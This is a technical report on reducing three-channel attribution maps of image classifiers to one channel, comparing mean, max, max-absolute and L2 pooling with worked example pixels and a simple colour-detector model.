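# Reducing multichannel attribution maps to one channel: mean, max, max-absolute and L2 pooling, and the loss of sign

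## What a multichannel attribution map is and why it is reduced to one channel

An attribution map is an array of scores describing how the output of a machine-learning model depends on each value in its input. Researchers use these maps mostly on image classifiers, neural networks that assign pictures to categories such as "dog" or "bus". They usually show the result as a heatmap with the same height and width as the original picture, using colour to mark the pixels that mattered. A colour image has three values at every pixel, and most attribution methods return a score for each, so researchers have to reduce the three scores to one before drawing the heatmap. The rule for doing this is called channel pooling. Papers often describe the rule in half a sentence or leave it to the default setting of a plotting library, although two rules applied to the same scores can give visibly different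 pictures.

### From an image to an array of scores

A computer stores a colour image as a block of numbers, with one number per channel at each pixel. A channel is one of the measurements recorded at that pixel. An ordinary photograph has three channels (red, green and blue), while some scientific cameras record a larger set of spectral bands. An image with C channels, H rows and W columns has C × H × W numbers, so a 32 × 32 colour thumbnail has 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072.

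These are 3,072 separate input variables to the network. An attribution method takes one output $f(x)$, normally the score for a single class, and assigns a number $R_i$ to every input variable $x_i$, where $i$ runs over every channel of every pixel. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) defines an attribution map as these numbers arranged in the shape of the input, so a three-channel image gives a three-channel map.

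Four methods come up again and again in what follows. The simplest is the gradient, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied to image classifiers:

$$R_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

Their reasoning starts from a linear model, $f(x) = w^T x + b$, where the size of a weight shows how much its input matters. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but near any given image it is approximately a linear function whose weights are the gradient.

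Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value actually present:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) interpret this product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. A positive score means the output would fall.

Both methods fail where the network's response has flattened out. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so the gradient attribution for $x$ is also zero, even though only $x$ changed the output. They propose Integrated Gradients, which averages the derivative along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input. The baseline is an input that represents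 the absence of signal, usually an all-black picture for images.

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example the derivative is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, exactly the change in the output. This holds in general, and the property is called completeness:

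$$\sum_i R_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

The sum runs over all C × H × W entries, so each channel of each pixel holds its own share of the difference. Programs approximate the integral with a sum over steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the difference, and they advise users to check that it does.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) does without derivatives. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start at the output, treat the whole of $f(x)$ as "relevance" to share out, and work back through the network one layer at a time. Neuron $j$ passes its relevance $R_j$ down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each of them supplied. Write $z_{ij}$ for the amount supplied by neuron $i$, its activation times the connecting weight:

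$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j} + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}\right)}\, R_j$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the denominator away from zero. If a neuron has relevance 10 and its two inputs contributed 6 and −1, then, ignoring $\epsilon$, the inputs receive 12 and −2. The total is still 10, and the input that opposed the neuron's overall response gets a negative score. Because every layer conserves the total, the pixel scores add up to $f(x)$, apart from what $\epsilon$ and the network's bias terms absorb.

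The last three methods are closely related, though their formulas differ. Ancona and colleagues proved that this form of LRP equals gradient times input when the network's only nonlinearity is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients also give identical scores on a purely linear model with a zero baseline. The plain gradient generally gives different scores, which matters a good deal for pooling.

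### What a positive or negative score means

Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two families with a toy model in which an investor's capital after ten years is 1.05 times the money in a first investment plus 10 times the money in a second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar would add more in the second. If the investor had put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the contributions would be $105,000 and $10,000, so most of the final capital would come from the first. Both rankings are correct because the gradient measures the effect of changing an input, while the contribution measures how much the input's present value added to the output.

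The sign of a score means different things in gradient maps and contribution maps. In a gradient map, it shows whether a small increase in that channel would raise (positive) or lower (negative) the class score. In a contribution map (gradient times input, Integrated Gradients or LRP), it shows whether the channel's actual value raised or lowered the output relative to a reference. The reference is the output at the baseline for Integrated Gradients and an output of zero for LRP.

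Gradient and gradient times input can give scores of opposite sign for the same input value. Many networks receive images with the average colour subtracted, so a dark channel may enter as, say, −2. If the derivative there is 0.5, the gradient score is positive and gradient times input gives −1. Brightening the channel would raise the class score, which its present darkness has lowered.

*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) explains that the gradient at a pixel in a colour image is a direction in red-green-blue space along which the prediction rises or falls, not direct evidence for or against the class. A positive red gradient and a negative green one therefore don't conflict, since together they mean that making the pixel slightly redder and less green would raise the prediction. In a contribution map, the same two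 scores do conflict, because the red value pushed the output up while the green value pushed it down. A pooling rule gives the same result in both cases because the numbers are the same.

Negative contributions can be informative. Samek and colleagues used LRP to explain the score for "9" on an image of a handwritten 3. LRP assigned negative scores to the gap at the upper left, where a 9 would have a stroke closing its loop, and positive scores to the gap at the lower left, where a 9 has no stroke either.

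Individual signs still call for some caution. Ancona and colleagues compared summed scores for random sets of inputs with the actual change in output after removing those inputs. The two agreed closely on small networks for at least some set sizes. On Inception V3, a large classifier of natural photographs, every gradient-based method they tested predicted the sign poorly. Some methods never produce negative scores. Deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP, is one of them because it assumes that the input holds no negative evidence.

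### Where pooling sits

Write $R_{c,i,j}$ for the score of channel $c$ at row $i$ and column $j$. Channel pooling applies one function $p$ at every pixel:

$$M_{i,j} = p(R_{1,i,j}, \dots, R_{C,i,j})$$

Reducing the map to one channel shrinks the array from C × H × W to H × W. It does not change the network or move scores between pixels.

The three channels can be shown together as a colour picture. Zennit's *Visualizing Results*, a documentation page for an open-source attribution library, includes the command for this but describes the resulting images as hard to interpret. Part of the difficulty is that screen colours cannot represent negative scores directly, so the software has to shift the whole range, and a score of zero appears as a middling shade. Three separate heatmaps avoid this problem, but the reader has to compare them by eye.

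The usual steps for producing a picture are to attribute, pool, normalise and colour, in that order. In Captum, Meta's attribution library for PyTorch, the plotting function first sums the channels. It then applies a sign option, which takes the absolute value by default, and divides by a threshold chosen so that a few extreme scores do not dominate the colour scale. Finally, it colours the map in shades of blue by default, or from red through white to green if the user asks for both signs. The code example in Zennit's documentation instead takes absolute values first and then sums them. The order changes the result because scores of opposite sign cancel in a sum, and taking the absolute value afterwards cannot restore them.

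Normalisation also changes how a heatmap looks, and its effects are easy to mistake for those of pooling. Bach and colleagues divided one of their heatmaps by its largest absolute score, which puts every value between −1 and 1 and keeps zero at zero. If the software instead maps the minimum and maximum scores to the ends of the colour scale, zero can fall anywhere on that scale. Zennit's page shows a signed pattern that looks mostly negative for this reason.

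To evaluate an explanation, researchers compute the attributions, pool them across channels, rank the pixels and then score the explanation. In the deletion test, also known as pixel-flipping, they remove pixels in order of their score and measure how fast the model's output falls. Samek and colleagues did this with small square regions, overwriting each with random values. Removing a location removes all its channels together, so the test needs one score per location. A localisation test also takes a single-channel map, and checks whether the high scores fall inside a region that someone has marked as relevant. Neither test depends on the colours used to display the map, but both depend on the pooling rule, so a poor result may be blamed on the attribution method when the pooling rule caused it.

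A few methods skip the problem. Grad-CAM works on the feature maps of a network's last convolutional layer, the grids of activations that record where the network has detected some learned pattern. It gives each feature map $A^k$ a weight $\alpha_k$, the average gradient over that map, and computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

before enlarging the result to the size of the image. What comes out has one channel and no negative values, as Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, point out, so there is nothing left to pool. One could equally say that Grad-CAM has a pooling rule built in, a weighted sum that then discards whatever is negative.

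When used on images, LIME and SHAP commonly give one score to each segment, a patch of neighbouring pixels that they switch on and off together. LIME gets the scores by fitting a simple model to the network's responses, while SHAP divides the credit using Shapley values from game theory. If the software copies a segment's score into an array shaped like the image, every channel of every pixel in that segment holds the same number, so averaging the channels leaves the score unchanged.

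### How the pooling rules came into use

Simonyan and colleagues wanted to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on a class score. For grey-scale images they took the absolute value of the gradient. For colour images they took the largest absolute value over the channels,

$$M_{i,j} = \max_c |w_{c,i,j}|$$

with $w$ the gradient. They gave no reason for choosing the maximum over, for instance, a sum. For their purpose the sign was dispensable anyway, since they were after the pixels that need the smallest change to affect the score the most.

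Two years later, Samek and colleagues used the phrase "color channel pooling" and chose the pooling rule to suit the attribution method. For gradients, they tried both the largest absolute value and the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares), and noted that both lose the direction of change. For LRP, they summed the channels, which can keep negative evidence visible. Shrikumar and colleagues also summed the channels, but incorrectly said that Simonyan's group had used the L2 norm. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote only that they aggregated the scores along the colour channel.

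In 2020, Arras and colleagues reported "no consensus in the literature" on the pooling step. They tried ten pooling techniques and, for each attribution method and metric, published the result of the one that did best. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (Tětková, Dreier and colleagues, 2024), which uses images of barley grains, lists pooling among the choices that can change what an explanation means. It names four rules: mean pooling (the average of the channel scores), max pooling (the largest score), max-absolute pooling (the largest absolute value) and L2 pooling, which it computes as the square root of the mean of the squares. This report compares these four rules.

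### Four example pixels

Four invented pixels will serve as test cases for the rules. These are their raw scores, before any pooling:

| Pixel | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 6 | −6 | 0 |
| C | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| D | 1 | −8 | 1 |

If the scores are contributions, every channel of A raised the class output and every channel of C lowered it by the same amount. In B, red raised the output and green lowered it equally. In D, green lowered it a lot, while red and blue raised it slightly. If the scores are gradients, the class output would rise if A got brighter, C got darker, or B got redder and less green. In D, reducing green would do the most to raise it.

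## Mean and sum pooling: the total is kept and opposite signs cancel

The most direct way to turn the scores at a pixel into one number is to add them up:

$$M^{\text{sum}}_{i,j} = \sum_{c=1}^{C} R_{c,i,j}$$

Mean pooling divides that sum by the number of channels:

$$M^{\text{mean}}_{i,j} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} R_{c,i,j}$$

The mean map is the sum map divided by C, which is the same at every pixel. Both maps therefore rank the pixels in the same order and get the same result in any test that uses only the ranking. They also produce the same picture whenever the software divides a map by a number computed from that map, as Captum does with its threshold. Averaging three channels instead of summing them makes both the scores and the threshold a third as large, so the scores divided by the threshold stay the same. The shared colour scale that Tětková and colleagues recommend for a set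 of images also makes the mean and sum pictures identical, as long as every image has the same number of channels.

The number of channels matters when comparing raw values. A mean of 3 corresponds to a total of 9 in a colour photograph, which has three channels, and 39 in a satellite image with 13 bands.

### Why the total survives

A method with completeness divides the difference $f(x) - f(x')$ among all C × H × W input values. Sum pooling only changes the order of the addition, first over the channels at each pixel and then over the pixels:

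$$\sum_{i,j} M^{\text{sum}}_{i,j} = \sum_{i,j}\sum_{c} R_{c,i,j} = f(x) - f(x')$$

For a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, sum pooling reduces 150,528 scores to 50,176 and keeps their total the same. With mean pooling the total is $(f(x) - f(x'))/C$, so multiplying by C recovers the original total.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) makes the more general point that if the scores add up to the output, a user can divide the image into any set of non-overlapping regions and sum the scores in each, and the regional totals will also add up to the output. Summing a pixel's red, green and blue scores is the same operation on a smaller scale. After pooling, a user can add the pixel scores over a region and find, for instance, that the background contributed 2 of the 10 units in a class score. Samek and colleagues listed as one of LRP's technical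 advantages that summing gives each pixel's total relevance without computing a norm.

The other three rules don't keep the total. Suppose the example pixels A to D make up a whole image and their scores are contributions. The twelve raw scores add up to −6, so the output is 6 lower than at the baseline. Sum pooling gives 9, 0, −9 and −6, which also add up to −6, and the means add up to −2, a third of that. The total is 7 under max pooling, 20 under max-absolute pooling and about 15.6 under L2 pooling. Rescaling can't correct these totals, because pixel B's raw scores add up to zero but all three rules give it a positive value.

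Conservation is a fairly weak guarantee. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) calls a heatmap "conservative" if its scores add up to the total relevance the model detected. The paper then describes two useless heatmaps that meet this definition, one that spreads the relevance evenly over the pixel grid and one that puts all of it on the first pixel. Displaying a heatmap can also break conservation. Captum cuts off the highest scores at the top of its colour scale, so the displayed values no longer add up to the change in output, even with the right multiplier.

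A plain gradient map has no such total to conserve in the first place. The channel sum still has a meaning there, but a different one:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{\text{red}}} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{\text{green}}} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{\text{blue}}}$$

is the rate at which the output changes when all three channels rise by the same small amount, which is roughly what happens when the pixel gets brighter. Mean pooling therefore turns a gradient map into a map of sensitivity to brightness. A change of hue that raises one channel and lowers another by the same amount doesn't register at all.

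### How opposite scores cancel

The means of the example pixels are 3 for A, 0 for B, −3 for C and −2 for D. The channels agree in A and in C, so averaging loses only the fact that there were three of them. D's mean is moderately negative, although its green channel scored −8, because red and blue offset part of that score and dividing by three shrinks the rest.

B scored 6 in its red channel, −6 in green and 0 in blue. The red score is twice that of any channel of A, but B's mean is 0, the same as for a pixel whose three scores are all zero. If the colour scale shows zero as white, B is white, and a viewer will naturally take it for a pixel the model did not use. Scores of 60, −60 and 0 would give the same white. In a ranking from most positive to most negative, B is in the middle, among the irrelevant pixels.

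The zero still correctly describes B's net contribution. If the attribution method satisfies completeness, B's three channels together account for none of the difference between $f(x)$ and $f(x')$. Replacing the whole pixel may still change the output, depending on the method. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (Ma, Yang and Townsend, 2026) defines channel scores whose sum always equals the effect of this replacement.

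### A colour detector

A very small model makes it easier to separate a true zero from a hidden colour contrast. Let the image be a single pixel with red, green and blue values between 0 and 1, and let the model subtract green from red:

$$f(x) = x_{\text{red}} - x_{\text{green}}$$

The weights are +1 on red, −1 on green and 0 on blue. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline give the same contributions here: the red value for red, the negative of the green value for green, and zero for blue.

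| Colour of the pixel | Red, green, blue values | Contributions | Sum (equal to the output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9, −0.1, 0 | 0.8 |
| Green | 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, −0.9, 0 | −0.8 |
| Yellow | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, −0.9, 0 | 0 |
| Black | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Zero is the yellow pixel's true net effect, since the model outputs 0 for both yellow and black, and painting the pixel black changes nothing. The summed map correctly shows that the pixel did not move the output, but it wrongly suggests that the model isn't using the pixel's colour. Lowering green from 0.9 to 0.1 would raise the output from 0 to 0.8. The summed map shows the yellow and black pixels in the same shade, although the yellow pixel has two large contributions that cancel and the black pixel has none.

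The gradient of this model is +1, −1 and 0 whatever the colour of the pixel, so its channel sum is zero in all four rows, including the red one, where the output is 0.8. If a larger model applied the same detector at every pixel and added up the results, its mean-pooled gradient map would be blank for every possible image, even though the model responds only to colour. The blank map means only that raising all three channels of a pixel equally doesn't change the output, not that anything in the image has zero net effect. Captum returns an all-zero picture for such a map and warns that it found no non-zero attribution values, which is true of the summed map but not of the raw scores.

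The amount of cancellation also depends on the baseline. If the red pixel's contributions are measured from a mid-grey baseline with 0.5 in each channel, the red channel contributes 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The green channel contributes −(0.1 − 0.5) = 0.4, because the pixel has less green than the baseline and green lowers the output. The sum is still 0.8, since the model outputs 0 for both grey and black, but both contributions are now positive, so they no longer cancel. A negative score in one channel therefore depends partly on the choice of baseline and is not always evidence against the class in that colour.

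Detectors of this kind occur in trained networks. Neuroscientists have long described cells in the visual system that some colours excite and others inhibit, and according to *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks* (2019), these broadly pair red with green and blue with yellow. In that paper, a colour inhibits a cell if the response falls below the response to an empty stimulus, much as a negative contribution lowers the output relative to a baseline. *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (2020) reports similar cells in convolutional networks, with green against magenta as the main axis. Magenta is red plus blue, so a simple linear detector for that axis could have weights of −½, +1 and −½ for red, green and blue, and its contributions would cancel on any grey pixel. It is harder to say how often this cancellation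 appears in the final heatmap, because a classifier combines many such cells and the attribution scores describe their joint effect on one output.

### Absolute value before or after the sum

Captum drops the sign after adding up the channels, and Zennit's example code drops it before. The two formulas are

$$\Big|\sum_c R_c\Big| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_c |R_c|$$

| Pixel | Sum | Absolute value of the sum | Sum of absolute values |
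|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| C | −9 | 9 | 9 |
| D | −6 | 6 | 10 |

When the absolute value is taken last, pixels A and C tie for first place and B ranks last. Taking the absolute values first reverses this order, so B ranks first, D is second, and A and C are at the bottom.

Let $P$ be the total of the positive scores at a pixel and $N$ the total size of the negative ones. The signed sum is $P - N$, the absolute value of the sum is $|P - N|$, and the sum of absolute values is $P + N$. The smaller of $P$ and $N$ is the amount that cancels, and the gap between the last two quantities is twice that amount. The gap is 2 × 6 = 12 for B and 2 × 2 = 4 for D. There is no gap if all the channels at a pixel agree in sign, so it never arises for methods that never return negative scores. The deep Taylor paper requires non-negative scores for a related reason: a model that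 detects nothing should get an empty heatmap, not one with equal amounts of positive and negative relevance.

Both versions are in common use, even for the same attribution method. With its default settings, Captum assigns B a value of 0 and D a value of 6 before it rescales the map. The plotting code in the official Integrated Gradients tutorial for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, would assign them 12 and 10. Moving the same scores from Captum to the TensorFlow code would change B from blank to the brightest of the four pixels. The tutorial's text correctly describes the rule as a sum of absolute values, but the comment in the code mentions only a sum of the attributions, so a reader who copies the code could easily misreport the rule. Zennit's documentation refers to taking "the (absolute) sum", which could also mean either formula, and only the code below it shows which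 one is meant.

The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* (2017) already used the sum of absolute values to dim the unimportant pixels of a photograph. It added that other reasonable approaches would probably work just as well. That is hard to reconcile with pixel B, which one reasonable approach dims completely and another leaves at full strength.

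For gradients, there is a good case for taking absolute values before summing. *AGOP as Explanation* (Katakam, 2026) defines the standard gradient map as the sum of absolute derivatives over the colour channels. For the colour detector, this formula gives 2 at every pixel where the signed sum gives 0, so it shows that the model is sensitive to colour. Adding the absolute values is reasonable because the positive and negative derivatives do not conflict.

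The case for summing absolute values is weaker with contributions. D's value of 10 combines 8 units that lowered the output with 2 that raised it, so it shows neither the net effect nor its direction. The four sums of absolute values add up to 40, although the image lowered the output by 6. The sum of absolute values also changes more with the baseline than the signed sum does. For the red pixel in the colour detector, it is 1.0 from a black baseline and 0.8 from a grey one, while the signed sum is 0.8 from both.

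### The signed sum in current practice

*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) compares 15 attribution methods, each of which returns a three-channel map. Its deletion and insertion tests rank whole pixels by the signed sum of their channels. The insertion test starts from a blank image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first. Kavak and Wachinger overwrite all three channels of a pixel at once with the average colour of the training images, so the ranking should reflect the channels' joint effect, and a large positive score in red shouldn't raise a pixel's rank if green cancels it. They would remove the example pixels in the order A, B, D, C. They rank tied pixels in reading order, so only position in the image separates a pixel like B from one that the model ignores.

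Some of their other tests skip the pooling and work on individual colour values. One picks random sets of 7,526 input values, about 5% of the total, and checks whether each set's summed score tracks the drop in the output. B's 6 and −6 are separate values in this test and can fall into different sets.

Ma and colleagues also use both the full map and a summed one. Their main deletion test uses the full map and removes single channels at single positions. For insertion, they sum the channels at each position and insert whole positions in order of the sum, partly to compare their method with ones that produce only a single spatial map.

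Kavak and Wachinger also use the sum for display, drawing every map twice. The first version shows the signed sum, with red for positive, blue for negative and white for zero. The second shows its absolute value on a scale from dark purple to yellow. Before drawing, they cap the size of the sums at the 99.5th percentile so that a few extreme pixels don't make the rest hard to see. B would be white in the first version and dark purple in the second. C would be blue in the first and the same colour as A in the second.

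Their paper refers to the signed sum in its description of the metrics but to the unsigned magnitude in its notes on the figures, so it is unclear which of these two maps the localisation tests use. The choice matters for a pixel like C, which ranks last by the signed sum and ties for first by its absolute value.

Colour conventions also vary. Alibi, another open-source explanation library, sums the three channels and keeps the sign in its Integrated Gradients example, but it draws negative pixels in red and positive ones in green. Red therefore marks evidence against the class in Alibi's figures, whereas it marks evidence for the class in Kavak and Wachinger's.

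## Max pooling: the most positive channel is kept

Max pooling gives each pixel the largest of its channel scores and ignores the others:

$$M^{\max}_{i,j} = \max_{c} R_{c,i,j}$$

Max pooling compares signed values, so it keeps 1 rather than −8. The example pixels become 3 for A, 6 for B, −3 for C and 1 for D. The main advantage of the rule is that scores don't cancel, so pixel B, which averaging leaves blank, is now the brightest of the four. However, pixel D appears weakly positive even though its scores total −6, because the rule keeps one of its two slight increases and drops the large decrease.

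Tětková and colleagues define max pooling this way and print the mean-pooled and max-pooled versions of one grain's gradient map side by side. Elsewhere, "max" usually means the largest absolute value. Osman, Arras and Samek (2020), in *Towards Ground Truth Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, list six pooling rules, including a "max-norm" that takes absolute values first. The documentation of Xplique, another open-source attribution library, describes its gradient method as returning "the max on the axis of channels", but those scores are already absolute. Julia-XAI, a family of explanation packages for the Julia programming language, has five preset rules for drawing heatmaps, which include the largest absolute value but not the signed maximum. D scores 8 under the absolute version and 1 under the signed one, so a paper that reports only "max pooling over channels" should also state which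 version it used.

### Why negative pixels become rare

A max-pooled pixel is negative only if all its channels are negative. Even a small positive score in one channel makes the pixel positive, no matter how strongly the other channels count against the class. The mean doesn't have this asymmetry, since a large negative score can outweigh several small positive ones.

A coin-toss model gives a feel for the size of the effect. If each channel's score were positive or negative with equal probability, independently of the others, then

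$$P(M^{\max} < 0) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{C}$$

Suppose the scores are pure noise, drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on zero, so that half of them are negative. The max-pooled value is negative only where every channel is negative, which happens at 1 pixel in 8 with three channels and 1 in 8,192 with thirteen. The average max-pooled value is about 0.85 standard deviations above zero with three channels and 1.67 with thirteen, so a map with no information in it would look like widespread support for the class.

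Real channels are correlated, so these figures illustrate the direction of the bias but not its size. If the channels at a pixel always agreed in sign, half the pixels would still be negative and there would be no bias in sign. For normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of channels, the share of negative pixels is $1/(C+1)$, or 1 in 4 with three channels and 1 in 14 with thirteen. Correlation can also increase the bias, as when a colour-opponent detector pushes the scores of different channels in opposite directions. Three scores that always sum to zero, for example, can never all be negative.

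The red-minus-green detector from the discussion of mean pooling is an extreme example. With a black baseline, its largest contribution is always the red value, because the green contribution is never positive and the blue one is always zero:

| Colour of the pixel | Output | Max-pooled contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Green | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| Yellow | 0 | 0.9 |
| Black | 0 | 0 |

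Max pooling separates yellow from black, which the sum could not do. But the green pixel, which lowered the output by 0.8, gets a slightly positive value, and no image could produce a negative value on this map. The unused blue channel alone rules out negative values, because its score is always zero and the maximum can't be lower than that.

When a pixel stays negative after max pooling, its value understates how strongly the channels count against the class, because the largest of several negative numbers is the one closest to zero. A pixel with scores of −1, −20 and −20 gets −1. In a contribution map, no channel exceeds the pooled value, so the pixel's total contribution is at most that value times the number of channels. Pixel C, pooled to −3, must total −9 or lower. Pixel D, pooled to 1, could total anything up to 3, and its actual total is −6. A negative pixel is therefore solid evidence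 against the class, but a positive pixel shows only that at least one channel supported it.

### A balanced colour scale on a lopsided map

Tětková and colleagues caution readers about lost signs, using as examples max-absolute and L2 pooling, whose outputs are never negative. The bias of max pooling is arguably easier to miss, because some negative values remain and a two-sided colour scale still seems appropriate. Tětková and colleagues use a scale that runs from red at −1 through white at zero to green at 1, much like Alibi's.

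The colour scale adds to the impression of balance. Zennit's symmetric option extends the scale equally far on both sides of zero, which is sensible for signed scores but can't restore evidence that pooling has discarded. In the four-pixel example, with red for negative and green for positive, the scale runs from −3 to 3 after mean pooling, and two pixels are red, C at full strength and D at two-thirds. After max pooling, the scale runs from −6 to 6, only C is red, at half strength, and D is faintly green. The colour bar is half red and half green in both cases.

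Max pooling therefore under-reports evidence against the class, and a viewer cannot tell this from the heatmap. A mostly green heatmap might mean that the model produced few negative scores, or that each negative score shared a pixel with a small positive score in another channel.

The bias also affects some attribution methods more than others. LIME copies each segment's score to every channel, so the maximum equals the mean. When gradient scores differ between channels, the maximum is higher than the mean. Two heatmaps in the same figure, pooled by the same rule, can therefore differ in their share of green partly because one method produces three distinct scores per pixel and the other produces one.

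Max pooling also changes the ranking of the example pixels to B, A, D, C, whereas the sum puts A before B. Suppose a deletion test replaces whole pixels, and that the contributions are exact and additive. Removing B first does not change the output, which falls by 9 only when A is removed. The max-pooled map would therefore do worse on the test than the summed map, even though both come from the same attribution scores.

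For gradient maps, max pooling gives the fastest rise in the output obtainable by increasing a single channel. At D this is 1, from adding a little red or blue, although reducing green would raise the output eight times as fast. There is no obvious reason to count increases and ignore reductions. The result also depends on how the image is encoded. If the network received photographic negatives, with its first layer adjusted to compensate, every derivative would change sign and D's pooled score would go from 1 to 8. Contributions measured from the matching baseline would not change. Signed max pooling is therefore easier to defend for contributions, where it at least picks out the strongest support at each pixel.

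### The minimum, and the opposite class

Taking the minimum over channels reverses the bias. The example pixels become 3, −6, −3 and −8, and a pixel is positive only if all its channels are. The two rules are mirror images:

$$\min_c R_c = -\max_c (-R_c)$$

This matters for a classifier with two classes whose scores are $f$ and $-f$. With gradients, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients, explaining the second class instead of the first flips the sign of every raw score. Mean pooling preserves the flip, so the second heatmap is the first with its colours swapped. Max pooling doesn't preserve it, so B gets 6 for both classes and looks like strong evidence for two incompatible answers. D goes from 1 to 8, so it appears to be weak evidence for the first class and the strongest evidence for the second.

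Showing the maximum and the minimum side by side avoids much of this problem. B would be 6 on one map and −6 on the other, and a pixel is blank on both only if all its scores are zero. In a colour image, a third map showing the sum would let the reader recover the remaining score by subtraction, though not which colour each score belonged to. That would take three heatmaps, as many as showing each channel separately.

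### The score furthest from zero

A different remedy is to pick the channel by size and then keep its sign:

$$M_{i,j} = R_{c^*,i,j}, \qquad c^* = \arg\max_c |R_{c,i,j}|$$

Pixel D now gets −8, A gets 3 and C gets −3. If positive and negative scores are equally likely at every size, half the pooled values are negative however many channels there are, so the bias of max pooling disappears.

Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, use this rule for reference answers. They set the weights of a small convolutional classifier by hand, so they could work out from the weights which input values had raised or lowered the class score. The resulting reference map has three channels. Some of the methods they wanted to test return only one value per position, so they also made a single-channel reference by taking the channel value furthest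 from zero.

The rule loses very little in their data. No position in the reference map has more than one non-zero channel, so the rule selects that channel, and a plain sum would give the same result. Signed max pooling would have replaced every negative value in the reference with zero. For example, one of their basic patterns has a row of three pixels with expected scores of ½, 0 and −½ in a single channel, before adjustment for the pattern's influence on the class, and zeros in the other two channels. Signed max pooling would turn that row into ½, 0, 0.

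Brandt and colleagues needed those negative values because they score positive and negative pixels separately. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, reached a precision-like score of 0.70 on positive pixels but only 0.47 on negative ones, since it tended to mark pixels as negative that were not. Grad-CAM scored 1.0 on the same measure for negative pixels because it never returns a negative value and so could not mark a pixel as negative wrongly. But it scored 0.19 for matching the reference at pixels that had actually lowered the output. Max pooling would probably push a signed map towards the same pattern, with few pixels wrongly marked as negative and many negative pixels missed.

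The furthest-from-zero rule does not determine which score to keep at pixel B, where red is 6 and green is −6. Brandt and colleagues state no rule for ties, and their reference maps never need one, but ordinary attribution maps can have several non-zero channels at a pixel. A program that takes the first channel with the largest absolute value will return 6 if the image is stored in the order red, green, blue, and −6 if the order is blue, green, red, which is the default in OpenCV, a widely used image-processing library. The same pixel would be the strongest support on one map and very strong opposition on the other.

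Exact ties are probably rare in practice, but near-ties cause the same problem. If the score with the largest absolute value is kept with its sign, scores of 6 and −5.9 give 6, while 6 and −6.1 give −6.1, so a change of 0.2 in one channel moves the pooled value by about 12. The mean and the signed maximum don't jump like this. The sign of the pooled value can also differ from the sign of the pixel's net effect. For example, scores of 5, 5 and −6 raise the output by 4 in total, but the pooled value is −6.

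The rule is also easy to get wrong in code. If a program compares the largest score with the smallest score instead of with the smallest score's absolute value, it always selects the largest score, which is the same as signed max pooling.

### Removing negatives before or after the sum

Sometimes a researcher wants only the evidence in favour of a class and sets negative values to zero. With a channel sum, the result depends on when this happens. Osman and colleagues do it after summing, in a rule they call "sum,pos":

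$$\max\Big(0, \sum_c R_c\Big)$$

Captum also sums first when the user asks for positive values. The alternative is to set each negative channel score to zero and then add up what is left:

$$\sum_c \max(0, R_c)$$

For B, summing first gives 6 − 6 + 0 = 0, while removing negatives first gives 6 + 0 + 0 = 6. For D, summing first gives 1 − 8 + 1 = −6, which becomes 0 once negatives are removed, while removing negatives first gives 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. If $P$ and $N$ are again the positive and negative totals at a pixel, summing first gives $\max(0, P - N)$ and removing negatives first gives $P$. The two results differ by the amount that cancels in the sum.

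With mean pooling, removing negatives last keeps the pixels that raised the output on balance, while removing them first keeps every pixel where at least one channel raised it. A researcher may want either. Max pooling gives the same result in both orders, which is the largest score if that score is positive and zero otherwise. B comes out as 6 and D as 1.

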